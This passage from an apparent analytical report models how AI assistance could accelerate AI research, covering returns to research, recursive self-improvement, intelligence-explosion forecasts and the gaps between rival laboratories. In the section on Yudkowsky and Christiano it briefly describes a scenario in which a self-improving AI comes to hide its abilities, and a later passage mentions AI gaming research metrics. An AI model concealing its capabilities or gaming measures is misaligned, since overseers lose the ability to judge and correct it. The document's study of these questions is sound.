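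The measurements could also be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small set of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The code comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without making a model much better at anything else. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text and a higher loss on each. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would hide some of the early progress and make the later bend look sharper.

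Comparing companies is even harder for the same reason. Two models that predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91, can have different losses per token. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, readers could compare how it changed over time with OpenAI's, but they could not tell from the levels which company was ahead.

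Lower loss also does not necessarily mean that a model is correspondingly better at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the rate Anthropic's models improved before October 2025, a 22-point gain would have taken almost a year and a half.

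In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, showed a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Two models with the same loss could then perform very differently on a hard problem, and a better base model might not bring an equal gain in problem-solving.

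Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time. That would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. If OpenAI released the compute figures for its 13 models, outsiders could estimate its software progress before and after February 2026. They would still need to know how much of the research behind that progress people could have done without AI.

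## What follows if the multiplier stays at three

The estimates so far describe the speed of research at one moment. If an AI makes researchers three times as fast and then never improves, the faster pace does not last, because the laboratory uses up its easier ideas sooner and each further gain takes more work. The laboratory keeps a fixed lead over where it would have been without the AI, but after a few years it is moving at about its old speed.

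### The law of idea production

Economists describe this effect with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, and its growth rate is the proportion by which it rises each year. I is research input, which combines labour and computing for experiments. θ is a constant that represents how productive research in the field is.

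The exponent λ determines how much extra input speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the input doubles the pace if λ is one, but makes progress only 1.4 times as fast if λ is one half. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this shortfall the "stepping-on-toes effect", because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and need coordinating.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. If β is one, software that is twice as efficient improves at half the rate with the same input, so a team of constant size makes slower progress over time. Cunningham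 and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When research input grows at a steady rate n, software efficiency can grow steadily only if I^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so that they cancel out in the formula. This happens when A grows at the rate r × n. If r is one, software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles.

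Strictly, r refers to cumulative input, the total effort so far. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that 200 people working for a year provide twice the cumulative input of 100. When yearly input grows at a steady rate, cumulative input grows at the same rate, so using either one gives the same r.

### How a single jump fades

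If research input jumps by a factor of m and then grows at its old rate n, the pace of software progress immediately rises by a factor of m^λ. But A^β then grows faster than I^λ, so the growth rate of A falls until it returns to r × n.

The lasting gain follows in two steps. Under steady growth, A is proportional to I^r, so multiplying the input by m eventually makes software m^r times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. At its old rate, A would have needed ln(m^r) / (r × n) years to grow by that factor. The r cancels out, which leaves:

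lead = ln(m) / n years

If a laboratory's research input doubles every year, tripling it puts the laboratory about 1.6 years ahead of its previous input schedule, and it keeps that lead. If only labour triples, and labour and computing have equal weights, research input rises by a factor of √3 and the lasting lead is 0.8 years.

Erdil and colleagues solve the formula exactly, which makes it possible to follow the gain over time. For a laboratory that starts from steady growth, t years of work after the jump are worth this many years of progress at the old pace:

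ln(1 + m^λ × (e^(λnt) − 1)) / (λn)

The table uses this expression with input doubling every year and λ equal to one.

| Time since the jump | Software pace, all input tripled | Lead | Software pace, labour alone tripled | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | none | 1.7 | none |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 8 months | 1.4 | 3 months |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 12 months | 1.3 | 5 months |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 16 months | 1.1 | 8 months |
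| 3 years | 1.1 | 18 months | 1.1 | 9 months |
| Long run | 1 | 19 months | 1 | 10 months |

The laboratory builds more than half of its lead in the first year. The lead is only in software, which accounts for between half and two-thirds of AI progress, so tripling labour alone gains the laboratory a total of five or six months of overall progress.

With a lower λ, the same lead takes longer to build up. If λ is 0.4, tripling all input makes software progress only 1.55 times as fast at first, and the lead after a year is five months instead of twelve. But the speed-up fades more slowly, and the lead still approaches 19 months.

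The growth rate of research input matters more. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that since late 2022 OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. If labour and computing are weighted equally, research input grows 2.9-fold a year, and tripling labour gains about six months of software progress instead of ten, because a company expanding this quickly would soon have had the extra input anyway.

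The formula may underestimate these leads because it treats a researcher who works three times as fast like three researchers, even though a faster researcher does not get in anyone's way as extra researchers can. If λ is one half for extra people and chips but extra speed counts in full, the lasting lead from tripling labour alone doubles to about 1.6 years.

### A constant multiplier with an ordinary pace

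If all input triples and λ is one, the software multiplier stays at three forever, even though the pace of progress returns to normal. This is because the multiplier is the ratio of progress with AI to progress without it, starting from the same software. After five years, the laboratory improves its software at almost exactly the old rate. Without its AI, it would improve at only a third of that rate, because it has already found the ideas that unaided researchers could have found easily.

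A few years after such a jump, the record of new models would therefore show no acceleration. Staff who said that AI tripled the speed of their research could still be right.

### What it takes to keep the pace tripled

A laboratory whose pace stays tripled makes nine years' worth of software progress in three years, compared with about four and a half years' worth if its input tripled once and then grew as before.

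To keep A growing three times as fast, research input must also grow three times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this calculation for technology as a whole. If the ordinary pace requires the number of researchers to grow by 4 percent a year, a pace ten times as fast requires growth of 40 percent a year, so a one-time tenfold increase in researchers would not be enough.

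If a laboratory's input used to double every year, it would have to triple at the start and then grow eightfold every year. Hiring and new chips still only double input each year, so AI has to provide another factor of four. With equal weights, raising research input fourfold through labour alone requires a 16-fold rise in labour uplift. The table shows the uplift needed to hold three different paces, again with λ equal to one.

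| Software pace to be held | Uplift at the start | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times the old pace | 3 | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 times | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 times | 9 | 36 | 144 | about 2,300 |

The first row applies to an AI that triples the speed of researchers. The AI brings a modest acceleration at first, but it must make researchers eight times as fast within a year to keep that acceleration going.

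The last two rows cover the range that Cotra considered for Anthropic. They give an uplift between eight and 36 after six months, so Cotra's guess of about ten is towards the low end.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The lead of ln(m)/n years does not depend on r, but r determines how much more efficient the software becomes. The value of r matters far more if AI labour grows as the software improves. Researchers have therefore tried to measure r in several fields.

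The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does this for language models, estimating that the efficiency of running AI on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year and the number of research staff about 2.4-fold. Taking logarithms gives 0.92 / 0.86, so r is 1.07.

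This shortcut can be badly wrong when growth is uneven. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. They measured research input by the number of tests per day and estimated efficiency from the program's playing strength. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, so the shortcut would put r at 2.4. Fitting the law to the whole history gave 0.83. That history includes a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions.

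For four other fields they had only an average rate of progress, so they combined it with broad initial assumptions about λ and β. They measured research input by counting people who published papers. The table also includes a later estimate by Ho and Whitfill for language models, also based on papers, and the 2026 estimate based on staff numbers. The ranges are 90 or 95 percent intervals.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
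|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, from staff numbers | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

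*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from evidence of this kind that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above one. Davidson and colleagues report that Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for r after allowing for the shortage of computing for experiments. In most of these fields, the data cannot show whether r is above or below one.

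### How weak the data are

Measuring λ and β separately is even harder than measuring their ratio, because when research input and efficiency both grow steadily, many pairs of values with the same ratio fit the data equally well. In computer vision, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 6 for λ and from 0.2 to 4 for β. The estimates for chess are tighter, at about 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, because testing effort there rose and fell independently of progress. The economic model *GATE* infers β instead of measuring it directly, dividing an assumed λ of 0.4 by an assumed ratio r of 1.25 to get 0.32.

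Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of figures on productivity and research for the whole American economy, but the two rose so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. They could rule this out for chess programs, but people may work harder on a program when improvements look easy to find, which would distort the result.

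It is also unclear whose research to count. Language models use "residual connections", a design that draws heavily on computer vision research, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the effort behind these models. Counting only one company's staff leaves out what the company learned from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of input and raise the estimate of r.

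Estimates of software progress vary even more. In the four sources behind the estimate of 1.07, efficiency grows between about 1.1-fold and about 3.2-fold a year. The figures also cover different periods. The staff numbers start in late 2022, while the 3.2-fold estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing Ho's estimate for Epoch AI, a tenfold gain each year, by the same growth in staff would give an r of 2.7, with a range from 0.8 to 4.5. If half of that gain came from larger training runs rather than research, r would be half as large.

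The law may also fail when research input changes very quickly. Ho and Whitfill object that it was built for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and that it sets no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. With an unlimited number of researchers, it predicts unlimited progress almost at once, although experiments would still take time to run. This is a serious problem for forecasts in which AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold, but it matters less for a tripling, which an AI company reaches within a year or two through ordinary growth in staff and computing.

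## What follows if the multiplier grows

An AI that never improves gives a laboratory a lead of some months, after which research returns to nearly its old pace. But the laboratory is using its AI to build a better AI, which should speed up its researchers more than the last one did. If that happens fast enough, the multiplier grows beyond three. This loop, in which AI systems improve their successors, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

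According to a July note from METR (2026), some people apply the term to any case where AI helps build better AI, while others reserve it for a feedback loop strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that builds its successor without people. Anthropic uses it in the last sense and says "we are not there yet." In the broad sense, the loop is already running wherever AI researchers use AI, so the dispute is about how strong it is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no people or chips.

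### Good, Yudkowsky and Christiano

The argument goes back to a 1965 passage by the statistician I. J. Good, which Ord quotes. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

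That conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives an example in which a machine's rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine that scores 1,000 would then improve only three times as fast as one that scores 10, and intelligence would grow little faster than in a straight line. According to the post, it is very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites another early critic, the AI researcher François Chollet, for the view that diminishing returns or more basic constraints would prevent a rapid takeoff.

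People who expect very powerful AI disagree about whether it will arrive suddenly. Paul Christiano argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse system, with almost as large an effect, will come before an incredibly intelligent one, so growth should speed up in stages. His test for this was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

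In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point. He accepted that weaker systems would come first, but denied that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have close to 95 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have brains much like ours but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. In one scenario he sketched, a company has an AI improve itself, sees good results, gives it ten times the computing power and soon has a system that can hide its abilities. Until then, the economy might grow at its ordinary rate.

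Christiano's essay had explained the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers constantly optimise for it and so tend to improve it steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the change in design between chimpanzees and people was still fairly small, so small changes can bring very broad abilities.

The events of 2026 support Christiano's view of the order of events, since AI that still needs human researchers has sped up research before anything superintelligent exists. But research could still accelerate suddenly later. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does 90 percent of the research instantly, the remaining human work limits the speed-up to tenfold, and at 99 percent the limit is a hundredfold. AI could improve steadily through this range while the speed of research rose sharply.

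### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI has replaced the researchers and the laboratory has a fixed number of chips. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the laboratory's research labour doubles. More labour speeds up progress, but the next improvement is harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra labour more than offsets the extra difficulty.

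This is the condition that r, the returns to research, exceeds one. With chips fixed, r has to be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative labour alone. If r is 1.2, doubling the labour eventually makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, which more than doubles the labour again. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

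Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought derive how long each doubling of software takes compared with the previous one:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra labour speeds up progress at a given moment. If people or AIs working in parallel do not get in each other's way, and labour and computing for experiments have equal weight, p is one half.

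If a laboratory's software has been doubling in efficiency every six months, and AI takes over the research and triples its pace, the first doubling after that takes two months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the first doubling | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.6 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 4.4 months | 2 months | 1.2 months |
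| Doublings after one year | 5.0 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Doublings after two years | 8.5 | 12 | 19.4 |

At the old pace, the laboratory would have made two doublings a year. It does much better even when r is below one. During the first year, the starting speed matters more than r, and an outside observer could hardly tell one value of r from another. By the end of the second year, a laboratory with an r of 1.2 is doubling its efficiency every three weeks, while one with an r of 0.8 takes more than four months.

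If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would become so short that efficiency would reach infinity in just under three years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Economists' formulas produce this result because they make the rate of progress depend on a power of A, the level of AI. If the rate is A × log(A) instead, growth is still faster than any exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

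Ord's more practical point is that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, shrinks towards zero. Suppose a company needs at least three months to train and deploy each new system. If the four systems it builds in a year raise efficiency twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold in turn, efficiency grows about a thousandfold, which is enormous but finite.

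Eth and Davidson list training time as one of two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, alongside scarce computing for experiments. They think companies could get around the training time obstacle, because more efficient methods shorten the time needed to train a model of a given quality. But a company that uses part of an efficiency gain to shorten training has less of it left to make the model more capable.

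### While people are still needed

An AI that triples researchers' speed has not replaced them, so we cannot predict its effects from r alone. At this stage, those effects depend on how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Using engineers' reports of their own speed-up, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents came into use. By this estimate, acceleration was not self-sustaining in September 2026. They say that the gain has been rising and that their calculation is rough.

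A loop that cannot sustain itself can still make progress permanently faster. At 9 percent a point, the loop has 9/15, or 0.6, of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In the long run, each point of progress from adding people and chips then leads to another 0.6 of a point through better AI help, which leads to another 0.36 of a point, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 points. Progress would settle at 2.5 times its pace without AI help, as long as the numbers of people and chips kept growing as before.

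| Gain in research productivity per index point | Strength of the loop | Long-run overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 6% | 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 15% or more | 1 or more | keeps rising |

This calculation uses the law of idea production and assumes that the gain per point stays the same. It suggests that the pace of progress can level off even while the labour uplift keeps growing. At 9 percent a point, an uplift of three becomes 12 after 16 more points. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, so this would take less than seven months. A leading company would therefore pass through a threefold labour uplift quickly, whether or not an explosion follows.

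The table also shows why forecasts differ so much. An increase in the gain per point from 3 to 6 percent makes a modest difference, but one from 12 to 15 percent removes the limit. Nobody can measure this gain accurately enough to say how close a company is to the limit.

### Three models and what they assume

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts once a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes no pauses for safety checks, legal review or letting people catch up, and no new chips. Three uncertain inputs drive the results:

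| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software improves at the start | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r, with chips fixed | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| How much more efficient software can become | a million to ten million billion times | 100 billion times |

The model lowers r each time software doubles, until r reaches zero at the limit of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimated that limit partly by guessing how much more efficiently than a human an AI could learn, and they call the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

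They estimate a probability of about 60 percent that AI makes more than three years of ordinary progress in under a year, and about 40 percent that it does so in under four months. The probability of more than ten years of progress in under a year is about 20 percent. Three years of progress can be a lot. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart, and the AI in this scenario would start at the level of the company's researchers.

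The result again depends heavily on the starting speed. In this model, three years of total progress equals about ten doublings of software. With an eightfold start and a p of one half, those doublings take seven months if r is 1.2 and 14 months if r is 0.8. With a threefold start, they take 19 and 37 months respectively. An AI that only tripled the speed of software progress at the start would therefore probably not cause what Davidson and Houlden mean by a dramatic explosion, even with r above one.

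In their 2025 forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need to get from one kind of AI to the next without AI help or larger training runs. They then divided that time by how much they thought AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Software multiplier | Time people would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
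| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The multiplier rises from five to 25 between the first two milestones. At a typical value of about 11, work that would otherwise take four years takes a little over four months. A software multiplier of three would come shortly before the first milestone, and a labour uplift of three would come even earlier.

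The medians look more precise than they are. The 80 percent range for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland also put a 15 percent chance on the superhuman coder already being a superhuman researcher, which would eliminate the first gap. They later warned that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that their own model gives only about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the one Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast.

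The group behind that forecast replaced it in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. The new model's date for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter.

METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared less than three months later, and Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from it. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of that speed-up below 4 percent, and it was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only AI or only human researchers. Kokotajlo,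 the most bullish forecaster, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

They tried several methods of forecasting it:

| Method | Expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for automation follow their recent trend | late 2027 |
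| Each index point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method discards most of the model's runs and keeps the few that were fast enough. This is reasonable if the model is sound and 2026 was one of its less likely outcomes. But if the model has a structural mistake, the remaining runs may fit November for the wrong reasons and forecast February poorly. Lifland and colleagues recognise this problem. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, and they could not settle on why the model had failed.

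The first method assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration, so it needs no feedback. A reader who doubts that r exceeds one can still accept an early date for fully automated research, and would disagree with Lifland and colleagues only about what happens afterwards. However, both the pace and the date depend on METR's estimate.

### The dispute of late 2026

By the autumn, the argument had spread well beyond forecasters. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

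Cotra concluded from METR's findings that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within about a year if the acceleration compounds. If researchers now do in a month what used to take them a year, better AI should soon let them do it in even less time. Cotra called the extrapolation naive. It depends on the acceleration compounding, and if the uplift rises too slowly, the pace will hold steady or fall.

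Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. It did so by combining persistence with a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, and Patel argues that the same strengths are useful in AI research. Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies do not need it to, because mathematicians want to understand things, while a company is satisfied if a method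 makes training cheaper or the model smarter, even if nobody knows why it works.

The analogy with mathematics is weaker when it comes to checking ideas. A computer needs little computing power to check a formal proof, but testing whether a training method works in a very large model may take a very large training run. AI can produce good ideas quickly, as it has in mathematics, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could test only some of them.

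Critics have also asked whether AI research has a clear score to aim for. One critic in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) argues that most of the work lies in defining measures that an AI cannot game. Patel answers that several measures already exist, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Useful methods also tend to improve many abilities at once. The Transformer, for example, was built for translation but also works for text and images in general.

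Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical, because the best researchers make many ideas work together and improve many measures at once. It estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in a model's later training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. An AI that raises one score at a time could do well in tests of automated research and still struggle to improve a real model. But a company can also train an AI to optimise several measures, so this argument supports a delay more than a permanent limit.

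A shortage of useful data could also slow AI progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' plan, in which automated researchers generate the text and practice tasks that train their successors. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields, so data work is easier to automate than it first appears. But the study covers only public data for predicting text, so it provides little evidence about teaching a model jobs for which few written records exist.

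In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues against an explosion. Naam expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's case in four claims: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research less than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money, and nobody has yet seen progress accelerate.

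Naam published the last claim on 27 September, and it looks weaker since METR reported in November that Anthropic had doubled its pace. The first claim rests on OpenAI's records of how often its agents finish tasks alone. Those success rates are still low but rising fast.

Naam's argument about cost has held up better. Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. A company can still accelerate for years if its spending grows fast enough, but then it depends on investment, power supply and chip production, which all grow much more slowly than software can improve.

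Smith doubts that the question of whether there will be an intelligence explosion deserves so much attention, since AI may become superhuman at most things within a couple of decades even without one. But the answer matters a great deal for an arms race, because it determines how much of an advantage a lead of a few months gives.

### Which assumption separates them

Both sides expect fast progress and accept that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about how much each improvement in AI adds to the next. According to METR's note, this is the most uncertain relationship in the model.

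If Naam is right that the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs, AI assistance would make the overall pace just 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run. A lasting speed-up of 1.7 requires a loop strength of about 0.4. Naam's estimate is consistent with METR's findings only if much of the recent gain was a one-time benefit from adopting coding agents, in which case the pace should fall back over the next year or two. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.6 implies that the pace should hold or rise somewhat. Cotra's extrapolation requires the gain per point to keep rising until it passes the threshold.

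Anthropic's staff surveys give a crude check on whether each point of AI capability is adding more uplift than before. Employees reported an uplift of about 1.2 in August 2024, 1.5 a year later, 4 in March 2026 and 12 that October. Uplift grew by about 1.5 percent per point on the company's capability scores in the first of these periods, and by about 7 percent per point in each of the next two. The rate therefore rose sharply when agents arrived but has shown no clear rise since. If employees exaggerate by the same factor every time, the exaggeration cancels out. But the surveys asked different questions of different people, so they could easily hide a moderate increase. At 7 percent per point, the feedback loop has a little under half the strength it needs to sustain itself, and the long-run pace of progress is 1.9 times the old one, close to what METR found.

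Once AI can replace the researchers, the outcome depends on r with chips held fixed. The estimate of 1.07 from staff numbers compares software progress with growth in staff alone, although AI companies' computing was growing even faster. If labour and computing are weighted equally, part of that progress came from the extra chips, and r falls to about 0.4 when the chips stop growing. With Epoch AI's guess that software improves tenfold a year, the same calculation gives an r of about 1.1. The calculation can therefore put r above or below one, depending on how fast software is really improving.

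Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 also includes an upward adjustment, because better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. The effect of smarter researchers may be the most important disagreement between the optimists and the sceptics, since smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, while extra copies mostly compete for them. Ord argues that models that count only efficiency give something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on its intelligence. Existing estimates of r come from fields where the researchers were people, whose abilities hardly changed while the software improved, so these estimates contain almost no evidence about how much smarter researchers would matter.

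## What a threefold speed-up does to the gap between rivals

A company whose AI speeds up its research pulls ahead until its rivals get the same help, so the size of its lead depends on how long they have to wait. The lead can be measured as a calendar lag or a capability gap. The lag is how many months after the leader a rival reaches the same capability. The gap is the difference in their capabilities at one moment, counted in months of progress at the old pace. Before any speed-up the two are equal, since a rival six months behind has six months of progress to make up. When both companies speed up, the gap can grow while the lag shrinks.

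### Deriving the gap and the lag

Suppose the leader and its rival both progress at the old pace, and the rival is T months behind. The leader then gets an AI that triples its overall pace, and the rival gets the same speed-up D months later. During those D months, the leader makes 3D months of old-pace progress and the rival makes D, so the gap grows by 2D. After that both move at the same speed and the gap stays constant:

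capability gap = T + 2D

The rival now makes three months of old-pace progress in each calendar month, so it reaches the leader's present level in a third of the time:

calendar lag = (T + 2D) / 3

If the rival has to build the AI on its own, it needs T months to reach the point where the leader was when the speed-up began, so D = T. The lag stays at T months, but the leader now makes three times as much progress in that time, so the gap triples to 3T.

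For any other multiplier m, the gap is T + (m − 1)D, and the lag is the gap divided by m. The table applies these formulas to a rival that starts six months behind, with all figures in months.

| Overall pace | Rival builds its own AI (D = 6) | Rival gets the AI after 3 months | Rival gets the AI at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | gap 9, lag 6 | gap 7.5, lag 5 | gap 6, lag 4 |
| 2 times | gap 12, lag 6 | gap 9, lag 4.5 | gap 6, lag 3 |
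| 3 times | gap 18, lag 6 | gap 12, lag 4 | gap 6, lag 2 |

An AI that triples only the speed of researchers raises the overall pace about 1.5-fold, so it belongs in the top row. It widens a six-month gap to nine months at most, while tripling the overall pace can widen it to 18 months. For a laboratory whose effective compute used to grow 27-fold a year, a six-month gap is about a fivefold difference in effective compute, and an 18-month gap is a 140-fold difference.

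### Unequal rivals and a changing pace

The formulas assume that both companies were equally fast before the speed-up, that both speed up by the same factor, and that this factor stays constant.

If the AI never improves, the speed-up fades. With research input doubling every year, tripling labour gives the leader about two extra months of overall progress in the first six months. A rival that started six months behind is then about eight months behind. When the rival gets the same AI, it receives the full speed-up while the leader's has partly faded, so the gap shrinks back towards six months.

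A rival with fewer chips may also gain less from the same AI, although under the Cobb-Douglas formula it gains just as much. With an elasticity of 0.7, a labour uplift of three makes the leader's software progress 1.6 times as fast as before. A rival with as many researchers but a tenth of the chips progresses only 1.3 times as fast as before. The leader then gains another two or three months of progress at the old pace every year, even if the rival gets the AI on the first day. The rival may also be unable to run as many AI assistants, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing stays the same.

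A larger speed-up has a larger effect. Suppose the AI triples the leader's overall pace but only doubles the rival's, and both get it on the same day. After a year, the gap has grown from six months to 18, and the rival's lag is six months. Both figures are the same as for a rival that has the leader's chips but has to build the AI itself. After two years, the gap is 30 months and the lag is ten.

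If each AI helps to build a better one, the pace keeps rising. Suppose it reaches 12 times the old pace, and the rival gets every improvement three months after the leader. Once the rival has also reached that pace, the gap is 6 + 11 × 3 = 39 months of old-pace progress, and the lag is 39 / 12 = 3.25 months. As the pace rises, the lag approaches the three-month delay, D, so the rival's original distance of six months hardly matters. A rival that builds everything itself still has a lag of six months, but its gap is now 72 months of old-pace progress.

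### How far behind rivals are now

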